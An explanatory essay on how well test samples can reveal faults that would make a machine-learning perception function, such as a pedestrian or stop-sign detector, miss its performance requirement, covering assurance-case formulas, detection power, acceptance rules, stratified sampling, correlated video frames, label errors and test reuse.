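# Whether a test sample can reveal the faults that would make a machine-learning function miss its performance requirement

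## The claim that a test sample can reveal faults, and its terms

A pedestrian detector is a trained model that takes in camera images and returns a box around each person it finds. It is one kind of learned function, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a training algorithm derives from examples. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. Before a detector goes into a vehicle, its developers usually run it on a test sample, a finite set of images in which human annotators have marked the pedestrians. They count the mistakes and use an acceptance rule to decide whether the detector passes. For example, a detector that misses 11 pedestrians in 1,000 would pass under a rule that allows at most 20.

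That pass supports accepting the detector only to the extent that a seriously faulty detector would probably have failed. Suppose a fault in training had made the detector miss most people in wheelchairs. If none of the 1,000 pedestrians in the sample used a wheelchair, the count would still have been about 11, and the faulty detector would also have passed.

### The 2019 claim and its formula

Safety engineers set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Robert Bosch and the University of York studied what such a case needs when the evidence is a test score. One of their conditions is that the test sample be "capable of detecting faults in the machine learning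 function" that would make it violate its performance requirements. A performance requirement is a stated limit, such as a maximum miss rate, overall or under a named condition.

Burton and colleagues derive their formula from a simpler one. Ideally, the trained model $M$ would give the specified output $S$ for every input $i$ in the input domain $I$, so that $M(i) = S(i)$. Nobody can write $S$ down for all street scenes, so they replace it with a contract. The contract has assumptions $A$ about the conditions of use, for instance that street furniture or a pushchair may hide part of a pedestrian. The inputs that satisfy $A$ make up the operating domain. The contract also has guarantees $G$ about acceptable behaviour in that domain, for instance that the detector finds a partly hidden pedestrian. A learned function will not meet its guarantees every time, so the contract requires that the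 probability of meeting them, $\rho$, exceed a set level called ContractPerformance.

The evidence enters as a measurement $E$ on a sample $s$. In the simplest case $E$ is the share of tests passed. Without its quantifiers, the formula is

$$E(s) > \text{MeasurementTarget} \;\Rightarrow\; \rho\big(G(i, M(i))\big) > \text{ContractPerformance}$$

The claim is that if the score on the sample exceeds a target, then the probability that the function meets its guarantees across the operating domain exceeds the required level. Burton and colleagues call this implication "postulated", which seems the right word because the score alone cannot establish it.

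Restating the implication as its contrapositive connects it to the wheelchair question. "If the score is above target, the function is good enough" is logically the same as "if the function is not good enough, the score is not above target". So the formula means that a function that misses its requirement will fail the test. But if the function does meet its requirement, the implication is true for any test, even one with a single easy image, because its right-hand side is true. The original notation has a similar weakness. It begins with "there exists" a sample, so, read literally, it is satisfied by any sample on which the function scores below target. The formula has content only if it covers the sample actually used and all the functions, sound and faulty, that training might have produced.

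*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives a concrete $E$ in its worked example, which concerns a component that detects cones. The component found 2,334 cones in its test data and missed 106, a recall (share found) of 95.66%. The method converts these counts into a belief of 0.9558 in the performance claim, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty is tiny because the sample is large. The paper then adds more by hand to allow for things such as insufficient knowledge of the dataset's quality. It is right to do so, because if all 2,440 cones stood in daylight, the counts would give the same 0.0008 whether or not the component could find a cone at night.

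### Four supporting claims that can come apart

Burton and colleagues name four claims that would strengthen the postulated implication:

- Fault detection: the sample can reveal the faults that would break the performance requirements.
- Representativeness: the sample resembles the input domain, so that a measurement on it indicates the value for the whole domain.
- Relevance: the measured quantity demonstrably correlates with the guaranteed one.
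- Extrapolation: results on the sample indicate performance across the whole domain, even where the causes of poor performance are unknown.

They associate fault detection and representativeness with the choice of test data, and relevance and extrapolation with the test results. A sample can satisfy one of the four and fail another, even though all four can sound like a single demand for a good sample. They also doubt that ordinary test datasets detect faults well.

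A sample in which half the pedestrians use wheelchairs would expose a detector that misses wheelchair users, but the overall miss rate on that sample would be useless as an estimate for an ordinary street. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians from ordinary streets can provide that estimate because it follows the operating profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in the operating domain. However, it may contain one wheelchair user or none, so it could miss the fault.

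Relevance can fail over a detail as small as a confidence threshold. A detector attaches a score to each box it draws, and engineers discard the boxes that score too low. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European street images. One of them, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.20% of the pedestrians when every box counted and 8.14% when only boxes scoring at least 0.5 did. Suppose the developers count every box, but the vehicle acts only on those scoring at least 0.5. If the detector draws no box around wheelchair users, a sample with many wheelchair users will still reveal that fault, but the measured miss rate will be a poor guide to the miss rate on the road. Another team might measure the relevant rate, at the vehicle's own threshold, but be unable to detect the fault because its sample contains no wheelchair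 users.

Extrapolating from a test sample is hardest when a fault has a cause nobody has thought of. A sample designed to cover rain, darkness and wheelchairs may reveal faults of each kind but give no grounds for predicting the effect of clothing. Clothing mattered in trials of automatic emergency braking by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. GovTech reported that the institute had earlier rated two of the car models at night with mannequins in dark clothes, and that in its 2025 study two models hit the mannequin in almost every scenario. According to CarSifu's *Car safety tech has ‘blind spot’ for high-vis jackets, study suggests* (2025), a Honda and a Mazda hit the mannequin when it wore reflective strips. These trials tested whole cars, so the cause may lie outside any learned function, but it would still have been unjustified to infer how the cars would respond to reflective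 clothes from tests with dark ones.

A sample can also be good for extrapolation but poor for detection. If a detector misses 18 pedestrians in a random sample of 1,000, that gives an unbiased estimate of its overall miss rate, with a margin of error, and the random draw includes unknown causes of misses in their natural proportion. But a detector whose true miss rate is 2.2%, just over a 2% limit, will miss 22 pedestrians on average in such a sample and will often stay within an allowance of 20.

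### What counts as a fault

A failure is a single wrong output on a single input. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats every incorrect response as a failure and defines the failure probability of a learned function $f$ as

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if $f$ gives a wrong output for input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr_X(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs. The second factor expresses the operating profile mathematically. The only randomness in the sum is in which inputs occur, because a trained function that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. If it gets an image wrong once, it will get that image wrong every time. Pai calls such errors systematic.

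Pai also shows how a performance requirement can be derived from a safety assessment. His example is an aircraft braking aid with a learned component that looks for No Entry signs on the airfield and helps to warn the crew. The assessment allows the warning to be lost once in a thousand flight hours. That rate, the other parts of the system and an assumed two signs per flight together give a limit of 2 in 10,000 per flight for the learned component.

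A fault is harder to define than a failure. In ordinary software, a fault is a static defect in the program, and repairing it removes the failure it causes. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) similarly defines a fault in an AI system as the root cause of a failure. However, Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, conclude that "no concept equivalent to a fault exists" for trained models. They point out that a trained model has no complete specification, because examples define the expected behaviour for only some of the possible inputs. Its requirements have to be probabilities, such as detecting 91% of stop signs. Missing one sign does not violate this requirement, and developers cannot locate and repair that one miss on its own.

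Both *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) and *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) accept that a single misclassification does not prove a bug, since no model is right every time. Researchers still use the word "fault", in at least three senses.

Some use "fault" to mean a defect in the training code or data. *TopoMap* (2025) restates Humbatova and colleagues' definition of a fault as an inadequacy at the task caused by a human mistake in development or training. Their taxonomy lists 92 types of fault, drawn from 1,059 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues and from interviews with 20 developers, as *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) recounts. This sense is more useful for repairing a training pipeline than for deciding whether to accept the trained function. A detector may stay within all its limits despite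 a badly chosen loss function (the quantity that training minimises), and one trained with flawless code may still miss wheelchair users because its training images contained hardly any.

Others mean a weakness of the trained model itself. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, look for subgroups, or "slices", of the test data on which a model does significantly worse than on the data as a whole. They give each sample an error value of 0 or 1, and a subgroup's error rate is the average of those values. The members of a subgroup must also share a describable property, such as being male and more than 90% occluded. Otherwise one could group all the errors together and report a weakness with an error rate of 100%.

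A third usage counts each group of similar errors as one fault. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) adopts it because one underlying cause can make many inputs fail, so a raw count of failures is a poor measure of how many distinct problems a sample has found. The approach goes back to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), which describes it as an approximation. A fault that has not yet produced an error forms no group, so the count leaves out the faults a sample has missed.

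From here on, "fault" means a lasting weakness of the learned function that makes it err on a recognisable kind of input. This is close to the usage of Gannamaneni and colleagues, but it omits their comparison with the average because acceptance depends on a limit. A subgroup with a 3% miss rate is weak compared with an average of 1%, but may still be within a 5% limit. A detector that misses 6% of pedestrians in every subgroup has no weak subgroup, but it exceeds the same limit, and the recognisable kind of input is then pedestrians in general. Gauerhof (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*. She writes that the best method in a comparison may not be good enough, and that a function with lower average performance may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

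A requirement-violating fault is one that makes the function miss its performance requirement in its intended conditions of use. Whether a fault qualifies can depend on the rest of the function. For example, a detector that misses almost nobody else can stay within an overall limit despite a weakness that would push a mediocre detector over it.

### How a fault leads to a failed test

Software testers have a model of the way from defect to discovery. *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) summarises the version by Ammann and Offutt: the test must reach the defective line, the line must corrupt the program's state, the corruption must spread to the final state, and the tester must be able to observe the damage. The last condition was a later addition, which *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) credits to Li and Offutt. A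 typical neural network has no defective line to reach, since every image passes through the same layers. What a sample has to reach is a region of inputs, and the conditions become these:

1. The sample holds a triggering input, that is, an input on which the fault produces a failure.
2. The function errs on that input during the test.
3. The label and the metric record the error.
4. The acceptance rule turns the recorded errors into a fail.

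An input of the right kind is not always a triggering input. If a detector misses 80% of wheelchair users, it still detects the other 20%, and testing it on one of them would not reveal the fault.

A static function always gives the same output for the same input, so a triggering input in the sample is certain to cause an error in the test only if the test bench feeds the function the same numbers as the vehicle would. Burton and colleagues point out that lenses, image filters and buffering may differ between the training platform and the vehicle. The test platform may differ from the vehicle in the same ways, so a fault that depends on the vehicle's lens may never show on images from another camera.

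An evaluation does not always record a detector's errors. CityPersons is a widely used dataset of streets in Germany and neighbouring countries, and Burton and colleagues used it for their experiment on a detector's internal feature maps. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, sort the people in it by posture into pedestrians (who walk, run or stand), riders, sitting persons, and others. Their evaluation counts only the pedestrians. They do not mention wheelchairs, but a wheelchair user would most naturally be classed as a sitting person. If so, a detector could miss every wheelchair user in the dataset without lowering its score. The default setting also excludes people less than 50 pixels tall or more than 35% occluded, which hides any fault confined to small or heavily occluded pedestrians.

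Even for the people who do count, the matching rule affects which faults the test can reveal. Under the usual rule, which Khoshkdahan and colleagues follow, a predicted box counts as a hit if its overlap with the true box, divided by the area the two cover together, is at least 0.5. A box of the correct size can be a third of its width too far to one side and still count, because the overlap is 2/3 of a box and the joint area is 4/3, which gives a ratio of exactly 0.5. Burton and colleagues include a limit on horizontal deviation among the requirements for their detector, and a fault that shifts boxes sideways could break that limit without adding a miss to the count. The count also assumes correct labels, but Jöckel and colleagues describe labelling as mostly manual and not always unambiguous. If the annotator overlooked a dark figure at the roadside, the test records no miss when the detector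 overlooks it too.

Finally, a test can record the misses a fault causes without changing the verdict, because the acceptance rule allows some misses. Suppose wheelchair users make up 0.1% of pedestrians, and the detector misses 80% of them and 1% of everyone else. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians then yields on average 0.8 misses among wheelchair users and about 10 among everyone else. Even with perfect labels and a metric that counts everyone, the expected total is about 10.8, well within an allowance of 20.

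The detection power of a test for a given requirement-violating fault is the probability that the test ends in a fail when that fault is present:

$$\text{power}(\text{fault}) = \Pr(\text{fail} \mid \text{fault present})$$

If any of the four conditions cannot be met, the fault does not contribute to a fail. When the verdict depends only on the total number of misses, a fail still counts as a detection even if unrelated misses contributed to it.

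If the sample is fixed and the faulty function is exactly specified, the outcome of the test is already settled, so its power, the probability that it reveals the fault, is 1 or 0. Power takes intermediate values when the sample is drawn at random, or when the fault could take many forms and the question covers all of them. Usually both kinds of uncertainty are present. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), engineers can often reason only in probabilities about the conditions that trigger failures in a complex operating domain, so the safety argument has to be statistical as well.

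A test's detection power is meaningful only if a detector that meets its requirement would usually pass the test. A rule that fails every function has a power of 1 for every fault, and a rule that allows no misses in 100,000 pedestrians has a power of very nearly 1, but both rules also reject sound detectors.

### The wording of the requirement decides what is a violation

Across the whole operating domain, the detector with the wheelchair fault has a miss rate of

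$$0.001 \times 0.80 + 0.999 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0108$$

or about 1.08%. If the requirement is a miss rate of at most 2% overall, the detector meets it, and the wheelchair fault is not a requirement-violating fault at all. A test that passes this detector has made no mistake by that standard. If the requirement is at most 5% for each subgroup, wheelchair users included, the same detector exceeds the limit sixteen times over, and a pass is a serious error. Nothing about the detector, the streets or the sample has changed.

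A detector can meet the overall limit even if it performs badly on a small group. If it misses 1% of other pedestrians and 80% of one group, that group would have to make up about 1.3% of all pedestrians before the overall miss rate passed 2%. If wheelchair users made up 0.1% of pedestrians, the detector could miss all of them and still have an overall miss rate of about 1.1%.

A limit for each subgroup helps only if the subgroups are well chosen. Suppose the requirement sets a 5% limit on misses for "people with a walking aid or wheelchair", and one in twenty of them uses a wheelchair. If the detector misses 80% of the wheelchair users and 1% of the rest, it misses 4.95% of the subgroup, just within the limit. The fault is hidden again, even though the requirement was written with disabled pedestrians in mind.

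Measured differences between groups suggest that this is a practical problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images, after labelling the age group of 20,115 people and the gender of 16,070. The undetected share of children exceeded that of adults by 20.14% on average. The overall gap between women and men was only 1.19%, but at night the detectors missed a higher proportion of women than of men. If a requirement set one limit for women and one for men without mentioning the time of day, a test against it could miss the difference at night. Li and colleagues labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, so their figures don't show how the groups compare among the pedestrians who are hardest to see.

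The requirements in the 2019 case study go beyond a single miss rate to cover the size of the pedestrian, the degree of occlusion, false alarms, misses and the position of the box. They use letters in place of numbers, such as C% occlusion, FN% misses per frame and H pixels of horizontal deviation, which is reasonable in a paper about method. A team that wants to know the detection power of its test first has to set these numbers, the confidence threshold and the list of subgroups, because they determine which faults the test should catch.

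## How likely a random sample is to reveal a fault

Suppose that developers draw their test sample at random from the operating profile, so that each input is independent of the rest. Let $p$ be the probability that one such input is a triggering input for a given fault. One input leaves the fault hidden with probability $1-p$, and $n$ inputs all do so with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the sample holds at least one triggering input is therefore

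$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a fault that affects one subgroup, $p$ is the subgroup's share of all inputs multiplied by the failure rate within it. The wheelchair fault affects a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of pedestrians, and the function misses 80% of them, so $p$ is 0.0008. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians therefore has a 55% chance of containing at least one input that triggers the fault.

Setting the chance to 95% and solving for the sample size gives

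$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the answer is 29,956, or about 30,000 inputs. A sample of 1,000 would have a 9.5% chance.

A fault that rare can still matter. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, convert misses per image into failures per hour by assuming that a car in a city must recognise about one obstacle a minute. On that assumption, a fault with $p$ at 1 in 10,000 causes a failure every 167 hours of city driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would have one every ten minutes. The required sample grows in proportion to $1/p$, so it soon becomes impractically large. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) estimates that testing a perception system against a super-human standard would take 36.9 billion frames even in its best scenario,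 which it calls hardly feasible.

### The rule of three

The same equation also works in the other direction. If $n$ independent inputs have produced no failure of some kind, then solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$ gives the largest failure probability that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, and this is approximately $3/n$. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. He applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper limits ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, give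 the exact limit for any confidence level $1-\alpha$:

$$p_{\max} = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

At 99% confidence the 3 becomes about 4.6.

The rule applies within subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for the side effects of drugs. A detector that misses none of the 30 children in a sample could still miss almost 10% of children. The other 970 pedestrians don't lower that limit unless there is reason to think the detector performs similarly on children and adults.

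### What the acceptance rule does to power

A triggering input in the sample gives the engineers a chance to notice the fault, for instance by looking through the missed pedestrians one at a time, but the verdict depends on the acceptance rule. Where the rule allows up to $c$ misses in $n$ inputs, and the function's true miss rate is $q$, the probability of a fail is

$$\Pr(\text{fail}) = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$$

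The probability that the test rejects the function is its detection power when $q$ is above the required limit, and its chance of rejecting a sound function when $q$ is below the limit.

Factories have long used this calculation to decide whether to accept a batch of parts. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a sampling plan by the same two numbers, $n$ and $c$. In *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, an operating characteristic curve plots the probability of accepting a batch against its true share of defective parts. The chance of accepting a bad batch is the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one is the producer's risk. Detection power is one minus the consumer's risk.

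The table gives the probability that a detector fails the test when the requirement is at most 2% misses. Under the first two rules, a detector passes if its observed miss rate is at most 2%. The last rule is stricter.

| True miss rate | At most 4 in 200 | At most 20 in 1,000 | At most 12 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (sound) | 5% | 0.15% | 21% |
| 1.5% (sound) | 18% | 8% | 73% |
| 2.2% (violates the limit) | 45% | 61% | 99% |
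| 3.0% (violates the limit) | 71.9% | 96.7% | 99.99% |

With 1,000 inputs, the ordinary rule rejects about 97% of detectors that miss 3%. With 200 inputs, it accepts more than a quarter of them. With 1,000 inputs, the stricter rule rejects nearly all detectors that miss 3% and most that miss 2.2%, but it also rejects 73% of those that miss 1.5%, which is well within the requirement. Only a larger sample reduces both kinds of error. With 2,000 inputs and an allowance of 40 misses, the test rejects more than 99% of detectors that miss 3% and about 3% of those that miss 1.5%.

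None of this helps much with the wheelchair fault. That detector has an overall miss rate of 1.08%, so it fails the "at most 20 misses in 1,000" rule in about 0.4% of samples. If the requirement sets a limit for wheelchair users, the acceptance rule has to count them separately.

### A worked case: stop signs

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work through an example with much smaller error rates. The learned function decides whether an image shows a stop sign. The dangerous error is to report with certainty that there is no sign when there is one. The test must show, at a confidence level of 0.9999, that the probability of this error is below 0.002. The test sample has 100,000 images, all with stop signs, since images without one can't produce the dangerous error. The function passes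 if it misses fewer than 149.

A function exactly at the limit would miss 200 signs on average, with a standard deviation of about 14 by the binomial formula. A count of 148 is more than three and a half standard deviations below that average, so such a function would miss 148 signs or fewer by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. A worse function would do so even less often. The test therefore has a detection power of at least 99.99% for any fault that raises the overall miss rate to 0.2% or more.

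As a result, some functions that meet the requirement will fail the test. A function with a true miss rate of 0.15% is well inside the requirement, but it would miss 150 signs on average and fail slightly more than half the time. To pass 19 times in 20, a function needs a true miss rate of about 0.13%.

Any overall limit averages performance across the operating domain, here German public streets, so a function can meet it despite a rare fault. A function could miss every sign partly covered with snow and still pass if such signs made up 0.1% of the total and it missed almost no others. Kläs and colleagues state that the calculation holds only if the test data are unseen during development, representative of the domain and correctly labelled.

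### Random and stratified samples

If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 1,000 pedestrians contains one wheelchair user on average, but it contains none with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. To test a 5% limit for wheelchair users, a team might want 200 of them, which would require a random sample of about 200,000 pedestrians.

Stratified sampling avoids this. The team decides in advance how many inputs to take from each subgroup, or stratum, and draws them at random within it. With the same total of 1,000 images, it might take 200 wheelchair users and 800 other pedestrians. If the rule allows at most 10 misses among the 200, a detector that misses 80% of wheelchair users is virtually certain to fail, and one that misses 10% of them fails about 99% of the time.

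If the detector misses 160 of the 200 wheelchair users and 8 of the 800 others, its raw miss rate on this sample is 16.8%. To recover the rate in use, the team weights each stratum's miss rate $\hat m_h$ by the stratum's share $w_h$ of the operating profile:

$$\hat m = \sum_h w_h \hat m_h$$

With wheelchair users at 0.1% of pedestrians, this brings the figure back to about 1.08%. The overall estimate is only slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.35 percentage points against 0.33 for a plain random sample of 1,000, because the 800 ordinary pedestrians still get nearly all the weight in it.

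The weights have to come from a source other than the sample, and they can change whether the detector meets its requirement. If the same detector were used in a hospital shuttle where wheelchair users made up 2% of pedestrians, the same test results would give an overall miss rate of 2.6%, exceeding a 2% limit. Keeping the strata separate lets the team recalculate the overall miss rate for each place of use without a new test.

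*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) builds a method on this idea for data that a component collects while in use. The method divides the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night with low wind, tallies successes and failures in each, and weights the situations by how often they occur. With the paper's usual setting, each tally has an uncertainty of $2/(N+2)$ after $N$ observations, which is 1 for a situation with no observations and 0.002 for one with 998. The paper compares the method with a single pooled failure rate for person detection by a model trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving images. The pooled rate hid both the weak situations and those with little data. The method assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation, so the average can still hide a fault confined to part of a situation.

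Stratifying by wheelchair use also doesn't help reveal faults unrelated to wheelchairs. For those faults, the sample is a random one of about 800, with slightly less power than before. Choosing which conditions to stratify by is a separate problem from the arithmetic.

### Frames that repeat one scene

The formulas above assume that inputs are independent, and Delseny and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail in practice. Driving data come mostly from video, where consecutive frames are nearly identical. Similarly, two hundred images of wheelchair users are much less useful for finding faults if they show the same ten people.

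*DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset for studying the effects of degraded camera images, has 78,080 frames. They are divided into 610 continuous clips of 128 frames, each about four seconds long at 30 frames a second, and some clips are corrupted copies of clean ones. Suppose a fault is triggered by something that stays the same throughout a clip, such as a pedestrian's clothing, and the trigger occurs in 1 in 10,000 scenes. The formula gives a 99.96% chance that the dataset includes the trigger if every frame is counted as a separate test, but only 6% if every clip is. The dataset's documentation recommends using the time structure of the clips, so a team that treated every frame as a new test would be responsible for the mistake.

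Repetition also makes the acceptance rule less likely to reveal a fault. Suppose a sample of 1,000 frames consists of eight clips of 125 frames, and a detector misses the pedestrian throughout 3% of clips and never otherwise. With probability $0.97^8$, or 78%, none of the eight clips triggers the fault, and the detector passes with a perfect score. The power is therefore 22%, compared with 96.7% for 1,000 independent frames. Most real cases lie between full repetition and independence. Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of frames by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of frames per clip and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures within a clip. Even a $\rho$ of 0.1 would make the 78,080 frames equivalent to about 5,700 independent frames for estimating a miss rate.

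Another reason to count encounters instead of frames is that a failure can depend on errors across several frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports experiments in which an automated vehicle followed another vehicle. Raising the share of frames with a detection reduced collisions only up to about 75%, and the length of the longest gap without a detection had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021), which discusses safety cases, similarly states that the hazard depends on a sequence of errors, such as repeated misplacements of an oncoming car that lead to a wrong speed estimate, while the component works on one frame at a time. If the requirement concerns such sequences, $n$ is the number of encounters in the sample, which may be a hundredth of the number of frames.

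### Missing and wrong labels

If a share $\lambda$ of the triggering inputs lacks a label, the test can't record a miss on those, and the chance of recording at least one failure falls to

$$1-\big(1-(1-\lambda)p\big)^n$$

With half the labels missing, the 30,000 inputs that gave a 95% chance of revealing the fault at $p$ = 1 in 10,000 give a 78% chance. A larger sample can make up for that, but not for $\lambda = 1$, where the annotators overlook exactly the kind of person that the detector overlooks.

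Standard datasets can be missing far more labels than one might expect. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had groups of people re-label the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used set of German street scenes. The original labels marked 896 pedestrians. Not counting very small figures and regions that the original annotators had deliberately excluded, the re-labeling added 228 pedestrians missing from the original set and corrected 156 badly placed boxes. Between 18% and 49% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, depending on how strictly one counts.

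*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to all object types in four datasets. Experts who reviewed a few hundred images from each found that the original labels omitted 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, 13.1% in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes the excluded regions, so it overstates how many objects the annotators missed by mistake. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the new annotators largely agreed, the missing labels amounted to between 2.4% and 7.3% of the original number. Objects with the wrong class were rare in all four datasets. Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or in crowds. Detectors also tend to fail on such objects, so $\lambda$ for a given fault may be higher than the dataset's average.

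Kläs and colleagues give the same reason for taking the worst case in their stop-sign example. They assume that every wrong label hides a real failure and add the share of wrong labels to the measured miss rate. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, the sample must contain fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. By the same reasoning, if 0.2% are wrong, the label errors alone reach the target miss rate, and no sample of any size could support the claim. The rates of missing objects in the four datasets don't carry over directly, because missing objects differ from wrong labels on stop signs, but even the lowest rate is twelve times 0.2%.

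Automatic labelling can make the problem worse. Many teams reduce the cost by letting a detector propose boxes, which people then confirm or reject. A person who only checks proposals will miss any pedestrian the detector did not propose. The 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues tested this kind of checking on known gaps in KITTI's labels. Out of 330 missing or misplaced labels, one detector's proposals revealed at most 186 and another's at most 260. Under looser counting rules, up to 66% were missed. Labels were missed mainly because the detectors had not proposed those objects. The study did not test whether a third detector would miss the same people, but models trained on similar images plausibly would.

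Suggested labels can also influence human annotators. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues compared annotators who saw a suggested class with annotators who saw none. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggestion raised the share of votes for that class by 16.8 percentage points. It had no such effect in KITTI, perhaps because cars and people are easier to tell apart than kitchen utensils.

### Using the same sample again

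The power calculation assumes that the function was finished without any influence from the sample, but developers rarely test only once. Suppose they produce 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 3%, test each on a fresh sample of 1,000, and release one that passes. Each version has a 3.3% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is nearly 50%. If all 20 are tested on the same sample, their results will be similar and the chance will be smaller, though still above 3.3% unless the versions behave identically.

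Retraining between tests does more harm than selection alone. A team that looks at its 30 misses, collects similar images and trains on them may end up with a detector that finds those 30 people but is hardly better at finding others of the same kind. The number of misses in the test then falls below 20 while the true miss rate stays close to 3%. If this goes far enough, the test sample becomes training data and the simple binomial formula no longer applies. The general theory that still applies gives much weaker guarantees. Delseny and colleagues consider a bound based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. For a model with a VC dimension of 100,000, keeping the gap between training error and error in use to about 0.00001 would require around $10^{15}$ samples.

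If the final decision uses a fresh sample, the original calculation applies again. When several tests contribute to one claim, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability among them, so each test is stricter and needs a larger sample. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, one best-case estimate for a system of redundant components rises from 1.5 billion frames to about 5 billion once it includes that correction and a separate test set for each component.

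### Gaps that training and test data share

Developers commonly collect one large set of images and split it at random, using most of it for training and the rest for testing. The test images are then unseen in training and are a fair sample of the collection, but the $p$ in the formula becomes the frequency of triggering inputs in the collection, not on the road. If the recording cars never drove past a rehabilitation clinic, the collection may contain no wheelchairs. The detector may then have learnt nothing about them, and because the test images don't contain any either, $p$ and the chance of finding the fault are both 0 for every $n$.

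The re-labelled KITTI data offer a rare chance to measure the effect of a gap shared by training and test labels. Penquitt and colleagues took three detectors trained on the original labels and scored them against both the old and the new ones. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes. The detectors scored 78.5, 74.7 and 65.3 against the original labels, but all scored about 27 against the completed ones. A general-purpose detector, Grounding DINO, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of the boxes originally counted as false surrounded real objects that had no label. The KITTI-trained detectors seem to have learnt which objects the annotators tended to leave out, which raised their scores on the old test labels because those omitted the same kinds of object. Some of the omitted objects lay in regions that KITTI deliberately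 excluded, so not all of the drop is a fault by KITTI's own standard. With new labels for other datasets, scores fell by at most 5.2 points on COCO and rose on Cityscapes.

Collecting the test data separately, with different routes, seasons and cameras, makes a shared gap less likely, but no formula gives how much less. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues saw no solution to the general problem of linking error rates on a dataset to error rates in reality. Kläs and colleagues offer a partial one for inputs from outside the operating domain, such as French streets for a car approved in Germany. They assume that the function fails on all of them. If such inputs make up 0.05% of use, the permitted miss rate within the domain drops from 0.2% to about 0.15%. A team could make the same assumption about conditions inside the domain that it never sampled. If those conditions made up 1% of encounters and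 the limit were 2%, roughly 1% would be left for everything else. But the team couldn't estimate the unsampled share from the test sample. Kläs and colleagues take their figure from fleet data and expert judgement, and an expert can only estimate the frequency of conditions that someone has thought of.

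## What a passed test says about the absence of faults

Detection power is the probability that a faulty function fails the test. Once a detector has passed, its developers need a different number: the probability that it is faulty all the same. Bayes' rule provides it if they can say how probable a requirement-violating fault was before the test. With $\pi$ for that prior probability, $w$ for the power and $\alpha$ for the chance that a sound function fails,

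$$\Pr(\text{fault}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi(1-w)}{\pi(1-w)+(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose that 30 of every 100 detectors from some development process have such a fault, and that sound detectors always pass. If the test's power is 90%, 3 of the 30 faulty detectors pass along with the 70 sound ones, so a detector that passes has a 4% chance of being faulty (3 in 73). If the power is 30%, 21 faulty detectors pass, and the chance is 23% (21 in 91). To reduce the chance to 1%, the test would need a power of 97.6%.

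Passing the test multiplies the odds that a detector has a fault by $(1-w)/(1-\alpha)$. A test that fails faulty and sound detectors equally often therefore doesn't change the odds, however hard it is to pass.

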